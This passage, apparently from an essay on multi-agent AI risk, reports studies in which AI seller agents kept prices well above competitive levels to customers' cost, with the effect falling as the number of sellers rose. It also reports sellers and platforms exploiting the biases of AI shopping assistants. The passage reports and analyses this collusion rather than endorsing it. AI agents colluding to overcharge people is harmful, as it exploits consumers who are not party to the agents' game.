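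The closest tests of harm to outsiders involve prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), AI sellers could profit at the expense of customers, who were not players in the game. Three patient sellers kept prices 36% above the level expected if each acted alone, but the figure fell to 11% with four sellers and 3% with five. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes related work in which online platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping assistants, harming consumers without any agreement.

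Having more sellers protected the customers because the sellers had to cooperate to overcharge them, and cooperation became harder as the group grew. Builders of a swarm could darken or overheat the Earth without cooperating, since each could do its share of the damage alone. Having more AIs would therefore make it harder to organise the restraint that people need.
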